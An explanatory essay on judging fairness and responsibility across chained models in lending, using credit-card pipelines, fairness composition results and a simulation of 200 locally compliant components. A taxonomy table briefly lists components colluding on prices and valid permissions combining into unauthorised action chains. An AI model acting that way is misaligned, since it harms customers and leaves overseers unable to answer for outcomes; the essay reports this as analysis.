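# Judging Systems of Interconnected Models in Financial Firms: Responsibility of the Single Model and of the Whole System

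## What is a system of models in a bank, and what is unclear about judging it?

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to help make many routine decisions about customers. A model here is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Most lenders use several models. They use one to choose whom to send offers to, another to catch fraud, and others to rank applicants by risk or set a price, and they combine these with written rules and human reviewers. The models, rules and people together form a system of models, and the whole system produces the outcome for the customer. Many of these systems are decision pipelines, which run in stages, with each stage passing on, rejecting or scoring the people whom the previous stage let through.

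Lenders test models for discrimination and other ethical faults, mostly one model at a time, but the customer is affected by the result of the whole pipeline. How judgments about the individual models bear on a judgment about the whole pipeline is less obvious than it seems, and the difficulty starts with how the models fit together.

### One applicant's path through a lender

Credit cards are a convenient example because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, has published a guide to the models for its own examiners. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) carries text from March 2007, and modelling methods have changed a lot since then, but it lists the jobs that lenders give to models. Models would do much the same jobs when someone applies for a personal loan. Which team owns which model varies from firm to firm.

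Ana, a hypothetical applicant, is 24 and has never borrowed. The bank's models can affect her before she applies for anything. A response model ranks people by how likely they are to answer an offer, so that the bank can save money by mailing only likely responders. A revenue model may also rank them by how much revenue each would bring in over the first twelve months. The marketing department usually owns both models. If Ana ranks low, the bank sends her no letter and has no record of having refused her.

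Suppose a letter arrives and she applies. The bank must now check that she is who she claims to be and that the application is genuine. An identity check might compare a photograph of her face with her passport and output a match score, while a fraud model outputs a probability or a flag. A fraud or security team usually owns both. A bad result ends the application or sends it to a person for review.

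The bank next assesses credit risk. It buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. FICO scores, the best known in the US, run from 300 to 850 in their classic version and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. An outside firm owns the formula and keeps most of it confidential. The bank's own credit-risk team may add an application score, which gives points for things like income, length of employment and time at the current address. Ana is a thin-file applicant, meaning she has so little credit history that any estimate of her risk carries a large error. When a file is too thin for an ordinary bureau score, some lenders buy one based on rent, utility bills and use of a checking account.

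Most scores only rank applicants, so management has to choose the cut-off below which the bank will not lend. It weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the extra bad accounts, so the approval rule tends to belong to the lending business rather than the modellers. Some banks use two scores at once. They give a card to applicants who clear both cut-offs, decline those who miss both, and decide the mixed cases by looking at past losses for that combination of scores. Other banks set a band of scores within which a person reviews the file.

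If Ana passes the earlier checks, a pricing model outputs an interest rate and another model outputs a credit limit, often using the same bureau score again. A product or finance team usually owns both models. The salient outcome, meaning the result that matters to her, is whether she ends up with credit she can afford and use, which none of the scores so far measures.

The bank continues to score her afterwards. It manages her account using a behaviour score, which summarises her payments and spending, often alongside a fresh bureau score. If she falls behind, the collections department uses another score to rank accounts by the likelihood of payment. Her rank helps determine how soon the bank calls her and whether it hands her account to an agency.

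### How the models depend on one another

The simplest dependence is that one model feeds another. The bureau score is an input to the approval rule, the price and the limit, so an error in the score carries through to all three. According to the FDIC, some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and a scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 18% of it. If her highest past balance was $1,000, the model calculates 90% instead, which suggests she is in financial difficulty. Her score drops, and the next lender sees only the lower score.

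One model can also filter the cases that reach another. The fraud screen determines which applicants the credit model scores. A fairness check on the credit model that covers only those applicants will look the same whether the fraud screen turned away a few genuine applicants or most of the genuine applicants from one group.

Models may share data even when no arrow connects them on the flowchart. One wrong entry in Ana's credit file can hurt her in the mailing list, the approval and the limit at once. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, uses the term "shared-environment coupling" for components that never coordinate but react to the same signals. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but the mechanism also applies to older kinds of models.

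Competition for the customer's attention is easier to overlook. For example, a bank might allow one marketing message per customer per month, and three models might each nominate one: a higher card limit, a savings account, and a cheaper loan to replace existing card debt. If the bank sends the message with the highest expected revenue, a customer might never hear of the cheaper loan, even if a model nominated it for her every month.

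Finally, one model's decisions become another's training data. To build a scorecard, a bank needs past accounts that went well, past accounts that went badly, and rejected applicants. The FDIC's rule of thumb is at least 1,000 of each kind of account and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and lending to them just to find out costs too much, so the modellers have to make assumptions, a procedure called reject inference. Past cut-offs therefore shape what a new model can learn. People whom the marketing model passed over are missing even from the data on rejected applicants.

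### The question as Kurshan and colleagues put it in 2021

*On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI* (Kurshan, Chen, Storchan and Shen, 2021) lists seventeen challenges that model developers in financial firms face. Two of the four researchers did the work at J.P. Morgan. Under the ninth challenge, they clearly state the problem of judging such a system: most firms' decision systems contain many interdependent models, and the definition of ethical behaviour "at the individual model-level vs. system-level remains unclear for most systems". They wrote little more about it. The paper surveys obstacles without experiments or formal analysis, and is best read as a record of practitioners raising the question.

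Without looking at the rest of the system, it is hard to say what ethical behaviour would be for the marketing model that passed over Ana. If anyone can apply on the bank's website, a low rank means she doesn't get a letter. If the bank lends by invitation only, the same rank amounts to a refusal. Starting from the whole system does not settle things either. "Creditworthy people of every group should get affordable loans at similar rates" may be a fine aim for the bank, but the fraud team can't work out from it what error rate to build to.

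Kurshan and colleagues argued that it is hard to achieve a desired property of the whole system by working on each component separately, because different teams and lines of business develop and own the components. Other teams own the source databases, and modellers have little or no access to them. Modellers also have little say over their own models. Business units and other stakeholders control most design decisions, often with little understanding of the technical or ethical issues, and the developers carry them out. Firms also tend to focus on regulated and highly visible models. They give less attention to operational models, such as those that authenticate customers, even though the kind of image processing used in authentication has a known risk of bias.

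Later evidence supports the point about control. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US finance. Interviewees repeatedly said that the fair lending team advises and the business side decides. One engineer explained that an executive may, within policy, judge a less discriminatory model not worth its cost, keep the original, and accept the legal risk. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the interviewees were describing the models under the closest legal scrutiny in the US. Some of the models a bank uses also belong to outside vendors. Black and colleagues note that US fair lending laws cover institutions that lend to consumers but not vendors of credit scores.

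Organisation is only half of the problem. A single manager in charge of every model in Ana's path could change any of them, but would still have to decide which properties to require of each model and which to require of the whole system. The available tests don't settle this choice. A component test applies an ethical or fairness check to one model in isolation. An end-to-end test applies a check to the pipeline's final outcome and counts everyone who entered the pipeline. If good results on the component tests guaranteed a good result on the end-to-end test, nobody would need to choose between levels. Whether they do is a question about composition, the combining of models into a system. A property composes if the system has it whenever every component has it. Many fairness properties don't compose, so stages that each pass can still form an unfair pipeline, and the ways this happens need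 separate treatment. Five years after the 2021 paper, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues still describe assurance in finance as commonly organised around individual models or components.

### Two meanings of "responsible"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility", which has both a narrow and a broad use. Kurshan and colleagues cite a review of published AI guidelines in which responsibility is one of the five most widely shared principles, along with transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm and privacy. There it means accountability and liability, but the industry also uses "responsible AI" as the name for the whole list.

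In the broad use, a responsible model has an acceptable ethical property. A credit model whose estimates are as accurate for women as for men is responsible in this sense, at least as far as accuracy goes, and an analyst can check this accuracy from data. The other use concerns who must answer for a result. When the bank wrongly turns Ana away, someone has to explain the refusal, correct it and perhaps compensate her. A scorecard cannot do these things, so this kind of responsibility must rest with people or the firm.

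"Acceptable" and "answerable" are plainer words for the two, and either can hold without the other. If a head of lending signed off a cut-off that shuts out many good borrowers, the result is unacceptable, but it is clear who answers for it. A pipeline may also treat people well for years while no one in the bank could say who is in charge of the whole, and this goes unnoticed until the pipeline causes harm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are concerned with cases where joint behaviour breaks a collective standard and no component's owner can properly answer for it, which is known as a responsibility gap. They propose that every collective outcome should trace back to a named human role. Whether naming someone is enough to make that person answerable is a matter for theories of responsibility.

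### Three fairness measures and the 0.8 line

Most of the exact work on systems of models concerns fairness, largely because fairness can be expressed in formulas. Kurshan and colleagues remark that other ethical principles are harder to quantify. This work relies mainly on three measures, which one invented lender can illustrate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Approved | 120 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
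| Applicants who would repay | 140 | 50 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 112 (80%) | 40 (80%) |

The pass-rate ratio is the share of one group that passes a stage or a pipeline, divided by the share of the comparison group that passes. Here it is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. People in lending call it the adverse impact ratio.

Equal opportunity requires equal pass rates among qualified applicants. If "qualified" means that an applicant would repay, this lender meets the requirement exactly, at 80% in both groups, despite the ratio of 0.75. The two measures give different results because a smaller share of group B would repay. Which measure matters more is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on why the groups differ. In practice, a lender cannot fill in the bottom two rows of the table because it sees repayment only from people it lent to. For everyone else, it must rely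 on the assumptions of reject inference.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar chances, regardless of group. If Ana and another applicant have the same income, debts and payment record, then approval chances of 70% and 68% are fine, but 70% and 30% are not. Let *p(x)* be person *x*'s chance of approval, and let *d(x, y)* measure how far *x* and *y* differ in the respects that matter for lending. Individual fairness requires that |*p(x)* − *p(y)*| is never greater than *d(x, y)*. We can speak of chances because luck affects the decision, for instance through which reviewer picks up the file. The hard part is defining *d*, because somebody has to decide which differences between people count, and by how much.

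A ratio needs a threshold before it can serve as a test. The usual candidate, 0.8, comes from the "four-fifths rule" for hiring in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, as worded in the federal regulations (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small.

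The invented lender shows why that room is needed. Its ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 line. Approving any three more people from group B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, but a standard significance test at the 5% level would still narrowly detect a gap between the groups. Anyone who cares about individual fairness will also want to know why those three got loans when similar applicants did not.

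Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A low ratio does not establish this by itself, because the employer or lender may have a justification. People use the ratio for screening, to decide where to look.

Under the heading of the "bottom line", the guidelines also directed agencies to look at the total selection process first. If it showed an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate the individual components. If it did not, the agencies would usually leave the components alone, with exceptions such as a requirement that courts had already found unrelated to the job. Lenders who borrow the guidelines' ratio and apply it to a single model skip the first step of checking the total process.

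In lending, the 0.8 figure is a convention. Black and colleagues found that lenders run adverse impact ratios on the models they consider riskiest, such as those for approval and pricing, but that the threshold for a closer look varies between firms. Interviewees complained that regulators had never given them a threshold. The original hiring rule is now in doubt too. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The employment discrimination statute behind the guidelines still allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law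 Review points out.

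## How can stages that each pass a fairness test make an unfair pipeline?

A lender that tests each stage separately can meet the 0.8 threshold at every stage and still fall below it overall. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in each of two groups. It screens them for fraud, decides whom to approve, and then sets an interest rate that only some approved applicants can afford.

| | Group A | Group B | Pass-rate ratio |
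|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Pass the fraud screen | 9,800 (98%) | 9,400 (94%) | 0.96 |
| Get credit approval | 5,880 (60%) | 4,888 (52%) | 0.87 |
| Get an affordable price | 4,704 (80%) | 3,617 (74%) | 0.93 |
| Whole pipeline | 4,704 (47%) | 3,617 (36%) | 0.77 |

The percentage at each stage is a share of the people who reached that stage. All three stage ratios are above 0.8, so the three component tests give the lender no reason to look further. Yet the pipeline serves 1,087 fewer people from group B than from group A, and its overall ratio is 0.77.

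The ratios multiply: 0.959 × 0.867 × 0.925 = 0.769. Three stages that each scraped through at 0.8 would leave a ratio of only 0.51. To be sure of 0.8 at the end, a lender with three stages would need about 0.93 at each of them, and a lender with five stages about 0.96. (How much of the gap each stage accounts for is a separate calculation, which belongs with the evaluation of whole pipelines.)

These are raw pass rates, so a difference in repayment might justify the 0.77. But the same multiplication applies when the lender counts only good borrowers, and it reveals a less obvious problem there.

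### Counting only qualified people

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out the rule for a two-stage filter. They start from equal opportunity, which compares only qualified people. For example, when a fraud screen is followed by a credit decision, the qualified people are those who would repay. Let *r*₁ be group B's pass rate at the fraud screen divided by group A's, counting only people who would repay. Let *r*₂ be the same ratio for credit approval, counting only people who would repay and passed the screen.

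1. Nobody gets a loan without passing the fraud screen, so a good borrower's chance of a loan is the chance of passing both stages.
2. In each group, that chance equals the chance of passing the screen, times the chance of approval for someone who has passed it.
3. Dividing group B's product by group A's gives *r*₁ × *r*₂.

If good borrowers in group B pass the screen at 95% of group A's rate and then get approval at 90% of group A's rate, they get loans at 85.5% of group A's rate. Bower and colleagues state this multiplication rule as a lower bound. If the first stage's ratio *r*₁ is at least 1 + *ε* and the second stage's ratio *r*₂ is at least 1 + *δ*, the pipeline's ratio is at least (1 + *ε*)(1 + *δ*). They had in mind an employer who deliberately favours a minority to offset a known bias, but the same algebra applies when the ratios are below 1.

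It also implies that the order of the stages doesn't affect the expected result. In the example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for a job, and the firm interviews 20 and hires 2. If minority candidates are three times as likely as majority candidates to be chosen at one stage and equally likely at the other, the expected number of minority hires is 0.5, whether the advantage comes at the interview stage or the hiring stage.

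If every stage reaches a ratio of 1, so does the pipeline. But *r*₁ counts people who would repay, and a fraud team has no reason to count them. Its job is to let genuine applicants through, so its equal opportunity test compares genuine applicants. The two counts can differ a lot, as these deliberately exaggerated figures show.

| Genuine applicants who pass the fraud screen | Group A | Group B |
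|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 450 of 500 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 450 of 500 (90%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| All genuine applicants | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Perhaps many of the good borrowers in group B have just moved for a job, and their new addresses and phone numbers look like made-up identities. The fraud team still reports equal opportunity, and by its own standard it is correct. Suppose the credit model then approves 80% of the good borrowers who reach it in each group, which also satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It approves 360 people from group A and 320 from group B, so 72% of group A's good borrowers get a loan, compared with only 64% of group B's.

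Bower and colleagues make the same point with job applicants who would do the job well but have poor CVs because nobody showed them how to write one. They call the assumption "a bit troublesome" and think it makes most sense when a single organisation controls every stage. A bank is a single organisation, but its fraud and credit teams have different goals and data. The fraud team could not easily run the right test, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

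A later stage cannot always make up for a gap left by an earlier one. Here the credit team could do so by approving 90% of group B's good borrowers, but its own component test would then show a gap in group B's favour. If the fraud screen had let through only 250 of those 500 people, approving all of them would still give group B only 250 approvals, compared with group A's 360.

A related trap concerns whom a bank includes when it tests a later model. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give an example that fits a pipeline after a small change. Imagine that every qualified person in group A has a 75% chance with a given model. In group B, half of the qualified people are certain to pass and the other half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. Now put two such models in a row. If their errors are independent, 56% of group A's qualified people get through both,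 against 62.5% of group B's. (The original example lets people apply twice and counts one success, which reverses the advantage, with 94% for group A and 87.5% for group B.)

If the bank tests both models on everyone who applied, it finds 75% for both groups on each model. If it tests the later model only on the people who reach it, it finds 75% for group A and 83% for group B. The product rule requires this second kind of figure, so an analyst who multiplies ratios from full-population tests will get the wrong answer.

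Gaps between individuals can widen in the same way. Suppose two applicants differ enough that a gap of 0.4 in their chances is fair, and a check passes them with chances of 0.9 and 0.5. Their chances of passing two such checks are 0.81 and 0.25, a gap of 0.56. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the gap can also widen when people apply to several lenders and need only one approval. With chances of 0.5 and 0.1 at each lender, the gap in the chance of at least one approval stays above the original 0.4 for two to eight applications. They also found that if every lender is fair and everyone has at least an even chance at each one, the chance of at least one approval is fair too. This result doesn't cover applicants with poor odds at each lender, who would seem to need the protection most.

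### Two fair models and one message slot

So far, each stage has served the same purpose, getting good borrowers a loan. Models with different purposes can interfere with each other more severely. The bank described earlier sends each customer only one message a month. One model nominates customers for a credit card offer, and another nominates customers for a message offering help to people struggling to pay. When both nominate the same customer, the bank always sends the card offer.

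Ben and Carla need help equally, and the help model nominates each of them with probability 0.5. The card model nominates Ben with probability 0.8 and Carla with probability 0.2. This can be fair for cards, because Ben travels a lot and is much more likely to want one. Each model therefore satisfies individual fairness for its own task.

1. The help message can go out only if the card model has not nominated the customer. The slot is free with a chance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for Ben and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for Carla.
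2. The help model makes its nominations independently. Help therefore reaches Ben with a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and Carla with a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. Since they need help equally, individual fairness allows no gap at all. The actual gap is 0.3.

More generally, if the help model gives both customers the same chance *h*, and the card model gives them *p* and *q*, their chances of getting help differ by *h* times the difference between *p* and *q*. This gap disappears only if the help model never nominates either of them or the card model treats them identically. The system can still be unfair when their needs really do differ slightly. If Carla needs help slightly more than Ben, so that a chance of 0.6 for her and 0.5 for him is fair, she gets help with a chance of 0.48 and he with a chance of 0.1. The gap is then 0.38, when a fair gap would be 0.1.

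Flipping a coin whenever both models nominate someone raises Ben's chance of help to 0.3 and Carla's to 0.45, which halves the gap but doesn't close it. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the problem is general. Whatever rule is used to settle conflicts between two tasks, there are models that are fair on their own but unfair once they share a slot, as long as people can be more or less alike for each task, rather than only identical or completely different.

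The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not how common they are. Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students whom a university could invite to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same time. They drew each student's suitability for the two events independently at random. When one event always took priority, between 20% and 23% of pairs of students had a larger gap for the other event than fairness allowed. When a coin flip decided the priority, both events had violations, in 20.5% of pairs for pizza and 14% for the seminar. The worst violations were often above 0.2, too large to be rounding errors. Because the students were simulated, the percentages are weak evidence about any bank, but the effect did not require a carefully chosen pair like Ben and Carla.

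In a bank, the two tasks would probably not be independent. If the card model selects customers who carry large balances, because they pay the most interest, it may fill the slots of the people who need help. A firm could also do this on purpose. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer who wants fewer women to see an ad for a technical job, and so aggressively advertises a different role for which many women qualify. They compare this to the illegal practice of steering minorities towards worse credit cards.

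Under their repair, RandomizeThenClassify, the bank first draws a task at random, using the same odds for every customer, and then runs only that task's model. If the result is negative, the slot stays empty. With even odds, the chances are as follows.

| | Card, Ben | Card, Carla | Help, Ben | Help, Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card offer always has priority | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bank draws the task first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

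The draw works because it multiplies every customer's chance by the same number, so a gap that was within the limit can only shrink, and equal chances stay equal. It also restores equal opportunity between groups. Whoever runs the messaging platform can introduce the draw, and the two teams don't have to retrain their models or talk to each other.

The drawback is that the bank sends fewer messages. For Ben and Carla together, the expected number of help messages stays at 0.5, but the expected number of card offers falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so only the card business loses messages. In the simulation, the draw reduced the expected benefit of the invitations by about 50%. Raising every candidate's chance of an invitation by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%. Dwork and Ilvento expect that a better method will be needed for practical adoption.

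The repair guarantees equality between customers, but not that anyone gets much help. A bank could satisfy the theorem by drawing the help task one time in a hundred, and Ben and Carla would each have a 0.005 chance of hearing about help. Where possible, it is better to remove the conflict. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school that serves free breakfast at the same time as an exam class, and could hand out the breakfast in bags instead. A bank could likewise stop counting hardship messages towards the monthly limit.

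A bank that instead adjusts one model to correct the final numbers may only hide the problem. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a jobs advertiser reaches too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. It bids more for women in general until the overall rates for men and women match. The adverts now pass the group test, but new mothers still don't see them, because the sellers still outbid the advertiser and the extra adverts go to women without small children. The advertiser may not be able to notice this, because data on job applicants rarely records who is a parent.

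### Fair within the group it sees

Some later stages judge people against the others who reach that stage. Other stages don't compare people, but still treat them differently depending on which batch they arrived in. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages of this kind can together treat similar people arbitrarily differently, even if each stage is fair to everyone it sees.

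A lender's invitations and pricing illustrate the proof, which is only a few lines long. Suppose the lender has divided its prospective customers into ten fixed lists by postcode. Each spring it draws one list at random and invites everyone on it. The pricing team then offers everyone invited the same rate, which is affordable if the draw picked list 7 and unaffordable otherwise. The invitation stage is fair because each person has a one-in-ten chance of being invited. The pricing stage is fair among those invited because they all get the same rate. Yet if two neighbours have identical finances but one is on list 7 and the other on list 8, the first is certain to get an affordable rate if invited and the second is certain not to.

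The size of this gap depends on when it is measured. Among people who have received an invitation, the chances of an affordable rate are 100% and 0%. Measured from the start of the pipeline, they are 10% and 0%, a difference of 10 percentage points. This difference shrinks as invitations become rarer, so an end-to-end test based on differences in chances could miss the problem, although one based on a ratio would not. Dwork and colleagues think the choice depends on what matters to people. If the pricing comes long after the invitation, customers will judge the lender by what happened after they were invited.

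Many organisations rank people within a batch. Suppose a reviewer may approve the best 20 files out of each 100. A file that would come tenth in a weak batch might come thirtieth in a strong one and be rejected. If the batches come from different branches, and one group mostly applies through a branch with strong applicants, its members will lose out to each other. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that puts every minority recruit on a team with a more experienced colleague as mentor, and later promotes the best performer on each team. The company means to help, but its minority recruits rarely come top because they are competing with their mentors.

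Testing the pipeline as a single block would catch many of these cases, but Dwork and colleagues see drawbacks in designing and judging it only that way. Teams can't tell from a bad result what to change. A good result holds only for the exact combination tested, but firms need to change their pay or prices as the market moves. Dwork and colleagues propose instead that the later stage follow a stated policy that limits how much a person's result may depend on who else is in the batch. The earlier stage must then form batches so that similar people have similar chances of landing in batches that the policy treats alike. The researchers proved that if it does, the pipeline is fair up to a known factor for every scoring method that follows the policy, including methods the firm adopts later.

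The easiest case is a later stage that ignores the batch. A lender does this if it scores each file on its own against a fixed cut-off, and any fair way of forming batches then keeps the pipeline fair. A lender that approves the best 20 in each 100 has to take much more care over how batches are formed.

A stage can also pass on more than a yes or no. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, describe a bank whose identity and money-laundering check uses nationality, place of birth and residency to produce a risk score, a use justified by the law on such checks. The bank then feeds the score into the model that sets credit lines for new customers. The credit model does not take nationality as an input, so a check of its inputs finds nothing wrong, but the score can carry that information. This is a position paper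 and gives no measurements for the example, but the mechanism is plausible, and neither model's owner would have broken a rule that applies to that model alone.

### When unfair-looking parts make a fair system

Component tests can also raise false alarms. In the example of Ben and Carla, suppose the card offer keeps its priority, so the slot is free with a chance of 0.2 for Ben and 0.8 for Carla. Knowing this, the help team changes its model to nominate Ben with a chance of 0.5 and Carla with a chance of 0.125. Help now reaches each of them with a chance of 0.1. An auditor who looked only at the help model would probably fail it, because it nominates one customer four times as often as another with equal need. The earlier model, which nominated both with equal chances, would have passed even though it made the system unfair.

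Dwork and Ilvento proved that this kind of correction works in general when a single model controls the outcome and everyone has some chance of reaching that model. Their basic method finds the person least likely to reach it and scales everyone else's chances down to match. The help team can do better than this by always nominating Ben and nominating Carla with a chance of 0.25, so that each gets help with a chance of 0.2. If the card model took Ben's slot every time, no help model could make up for it.

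The same cancelling happens between groups. In the hiring example from Bower and colleagues, suppose the firm triples minority applicants' chances at the interview stage and then cuts their chances to a third at the hiring stage. Each stage treats the groups very differently, but the minority's expected share of the two hires is 0.2 people, or 10%, the same as its share of the applicants.

A bank should be careful about relying on such corrections. The help team's correction depends on how the card model behaves today, so if the card team retrains its model to give Ben and Carla equal chances of an offer, the adjusted help model will make the pipeline unfair. The help team also needs each customer's chance of a card offer, but another team holds that information, and using it may raise privacy problems. When the gaps cancel only between groups, different people gain at one stage and lose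 at the other.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest that a model should come with a description of the inputs it expects and of how the firm will use its output, so that an auditor can judge it in context. For the help model, this would mean recording the card model's priority and nomination rates and repeating the test whenever those rates change.

### What later work has added

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly add more ways fairness can fail, and none offers a general guarantee. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give a short proof that every component can pass its own check on every decision while the system breaks a collective limit. They call the result "deliberately modest".

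The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that periods with no gap between the groups' acceptance rates can add up to a gap arbitrarily close to the maximum. The extreme cases accept everyone in one period and nobody in another. In a milder example, a lender gets 900 applications from group A and 100 from group B in January, and approves 70% of each. In February it gets 100 from group A and 900 from group B and, having become more cautious, approves 30% of each. Both monthly reports show a ratio of 1 between the groups' approval rates. Over the two months, however, the lender has approved 660 of 1,000 people from group A and 340 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.52. Whether this is unfair depends on why the lender became cautious just when most of group B applied, but someone who read only the monthly reports would have no reason to ask.

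Running more tests on each model will not show that the whole pipeline is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify even a single model as fair. Later stages also have fewer people left to test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard measures often flag gaps that are only noise when groups are small, while fixed thresholds miss real gaps in larger groups.

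Unlike fairness, differential privacy composes predictably. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Each release has a privacy loss, and the total loss is at most the sum. If one team's release has a loss of 0.5 and another's has 0.3, their combined loss is at most 0.8, even if the teams never spoke. A bank can therefore set a total budget and divide it among its teams. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws the same contrast and describes the composition of fairness guarantees as "little-understood". Dwork and Ilvento explain that a fairness budget is harder to set because combining models can shrink a gap as well as widen it, and a gap that is harmless for card offers may be far too large for hardship help.

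## How do shared data, shared vendors and feedback cause harm when no model fails its test?

Most of the stages described so far affect one another directly, because one filters the people who reach the next or takes a slot that another needed. Models can also harm the same customer without any such link. They may all rely on the same thin credit file, learn from data shaped by earlier decisions, or have been sold by one vendor to rival lenders. The owner of each model can then truthfully report that it passed its test, even though some customers get bad outcomes from all of them.

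### One cautious rule, applied two hundred times

The counterexample behind the short proof by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues concerns thin-file applicants like Ana. Two groups are equally creditworthy, but the people in one of them have thin files, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious lender deducts a penalty for this. Leaving out random error, the formula is:

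score = estimate − (penalty weight × uncertainty)

The lender approves anyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off. In the proof's simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones, average creditworthiness is 0.5 in both groups, and the penalty weight starts near 0.3. To show how the penalty works, the table adds invented values of 0.2 for the cut-off and 0.9 for the later penalty weight.

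| Penalty weight | Deduction, ordinary file | Deduction, thin file | Estimate needed, ordinary file | Estimate needed, thin file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.29 | 0.395 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.585 | 0.47 | 0.785 |

At the lower weight, an applicant in either group with an average estimate of 0.5 gets a loan. At the higher weight, she gets one only if she has an ordinary file. Tripling the weight triples the difference between the two deductions, from 0.105 to 0.315, although the applicants are the same.

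The local check in the proof tests whether two applicants with the same score, in the same decision context, get the same decision. They always do, because they face the same cut-off. The researchers simulated 200 components, each subject to this check, assessing applicants over 400 steps, and ran the simulation with 20 random seeds. The components never communicated, but they all became more cautious in response to one shared signal about losses on the loan portfolio. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no component ever failed its check.

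This result is less striking than it sounds because the check is so easy to pass. Any model that compares a score with a fixed cut-off will pass, even one that openly deducts 0.2 from every woman's score. Each component's approval rates already differ between the groups, so a lender could have found the problem by calculating the ordinary pass-rate ratio for a single component. The counterexample also works with just one component, so it doesn't need a population. In the Ben and Carla example, by contrast, each model was fair for its own task but the system was not. This example therefore shows the weakness of the local check at least as much as a failure of composition.

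The simulation is more informative about timing. A lender that tested its components at launch and tolerated a gap of 5 percentage points would probably have approved all of them. The shared loss signal then made them all stricter about the same thing, so an applicant refused by one component would have gained little by trying another.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are open about the limits. They don't expect the size of the effect to carry over to real banks, and the limit of 0.05 that they set on the gap is a simulation setting, not a legal threshold. In a second version of the simulation, a monitor watched the overall gap and restricted some components whenever it passed 0.05, which held the gap at 0.052. But this monitor had direct access to the true gap and acted without delay. A bank often lacks reliable data on who belongs to which group. (The same researchers' statistic for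 spotting drift in a system's behaviour is a matter for the evaluation of whole pipelines.)

They list six ways in which local compliance can fail to add up to collective compliance.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Each component meets its own standard, but the overall result, such as the approval gap, breaks the collective one |
| Interaction | Components respond strategically to one another, for example by colluding on prices |
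| Shared environment | Components that never coordinate react to the same signal and exclude the same people |
| Shared information | A message, memory or data store carries something from one component into another's decisions |
| Permissions | Permissions that are each valid combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised |
| Accountability | No component or owner can explain or answer for the joint result |

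The thin-file simulation mainly illustrates the shared-environment type, along with a difference in how well the lender can measure the two groups. The proof does not show how often any of the six types occurs.

### A score built for one purpose and used for another

The shared-information type is easiest to see when a bank reuses a score. Ramadan and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that passes its money-laundering risk score to the model that sets credit lines. They distinguish two reasons why a seemingly neutral input can stand in for a protected characteristic. First, the two may be related in society. Where people live is related to race, for instance, so in 2016 Amazon's delivery software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free service even though it didn't use anyone's ethnicity. Second, an earlier model in the firm may have processed the protected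 characteristic and passed on the result.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a group of customers have all cleared the money-laundering check and are equally likely to repay, but the check gave a high risk score to 30% of those born abroad and 5% of those born in the country. If the credit model sets a line of $4,000 for a low score and $2,000 for a high one, the average line is $3,400 for customers born abroad and $3,900 for the rest.

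Ramadan and colleagues call data "explanatory" when there is a reasonable justification for using it in a given decision, even if this leads to unequal results. A legal duty justifies using birthplace in the first model, but that duty gives the bank no reason to think that a customer will miss a card payment, so it does not justify letting birthplace affect the credit model through the first model's score. A bank could avoid the problem by passing on to the credit model only the fact that the customer has cleared the check.

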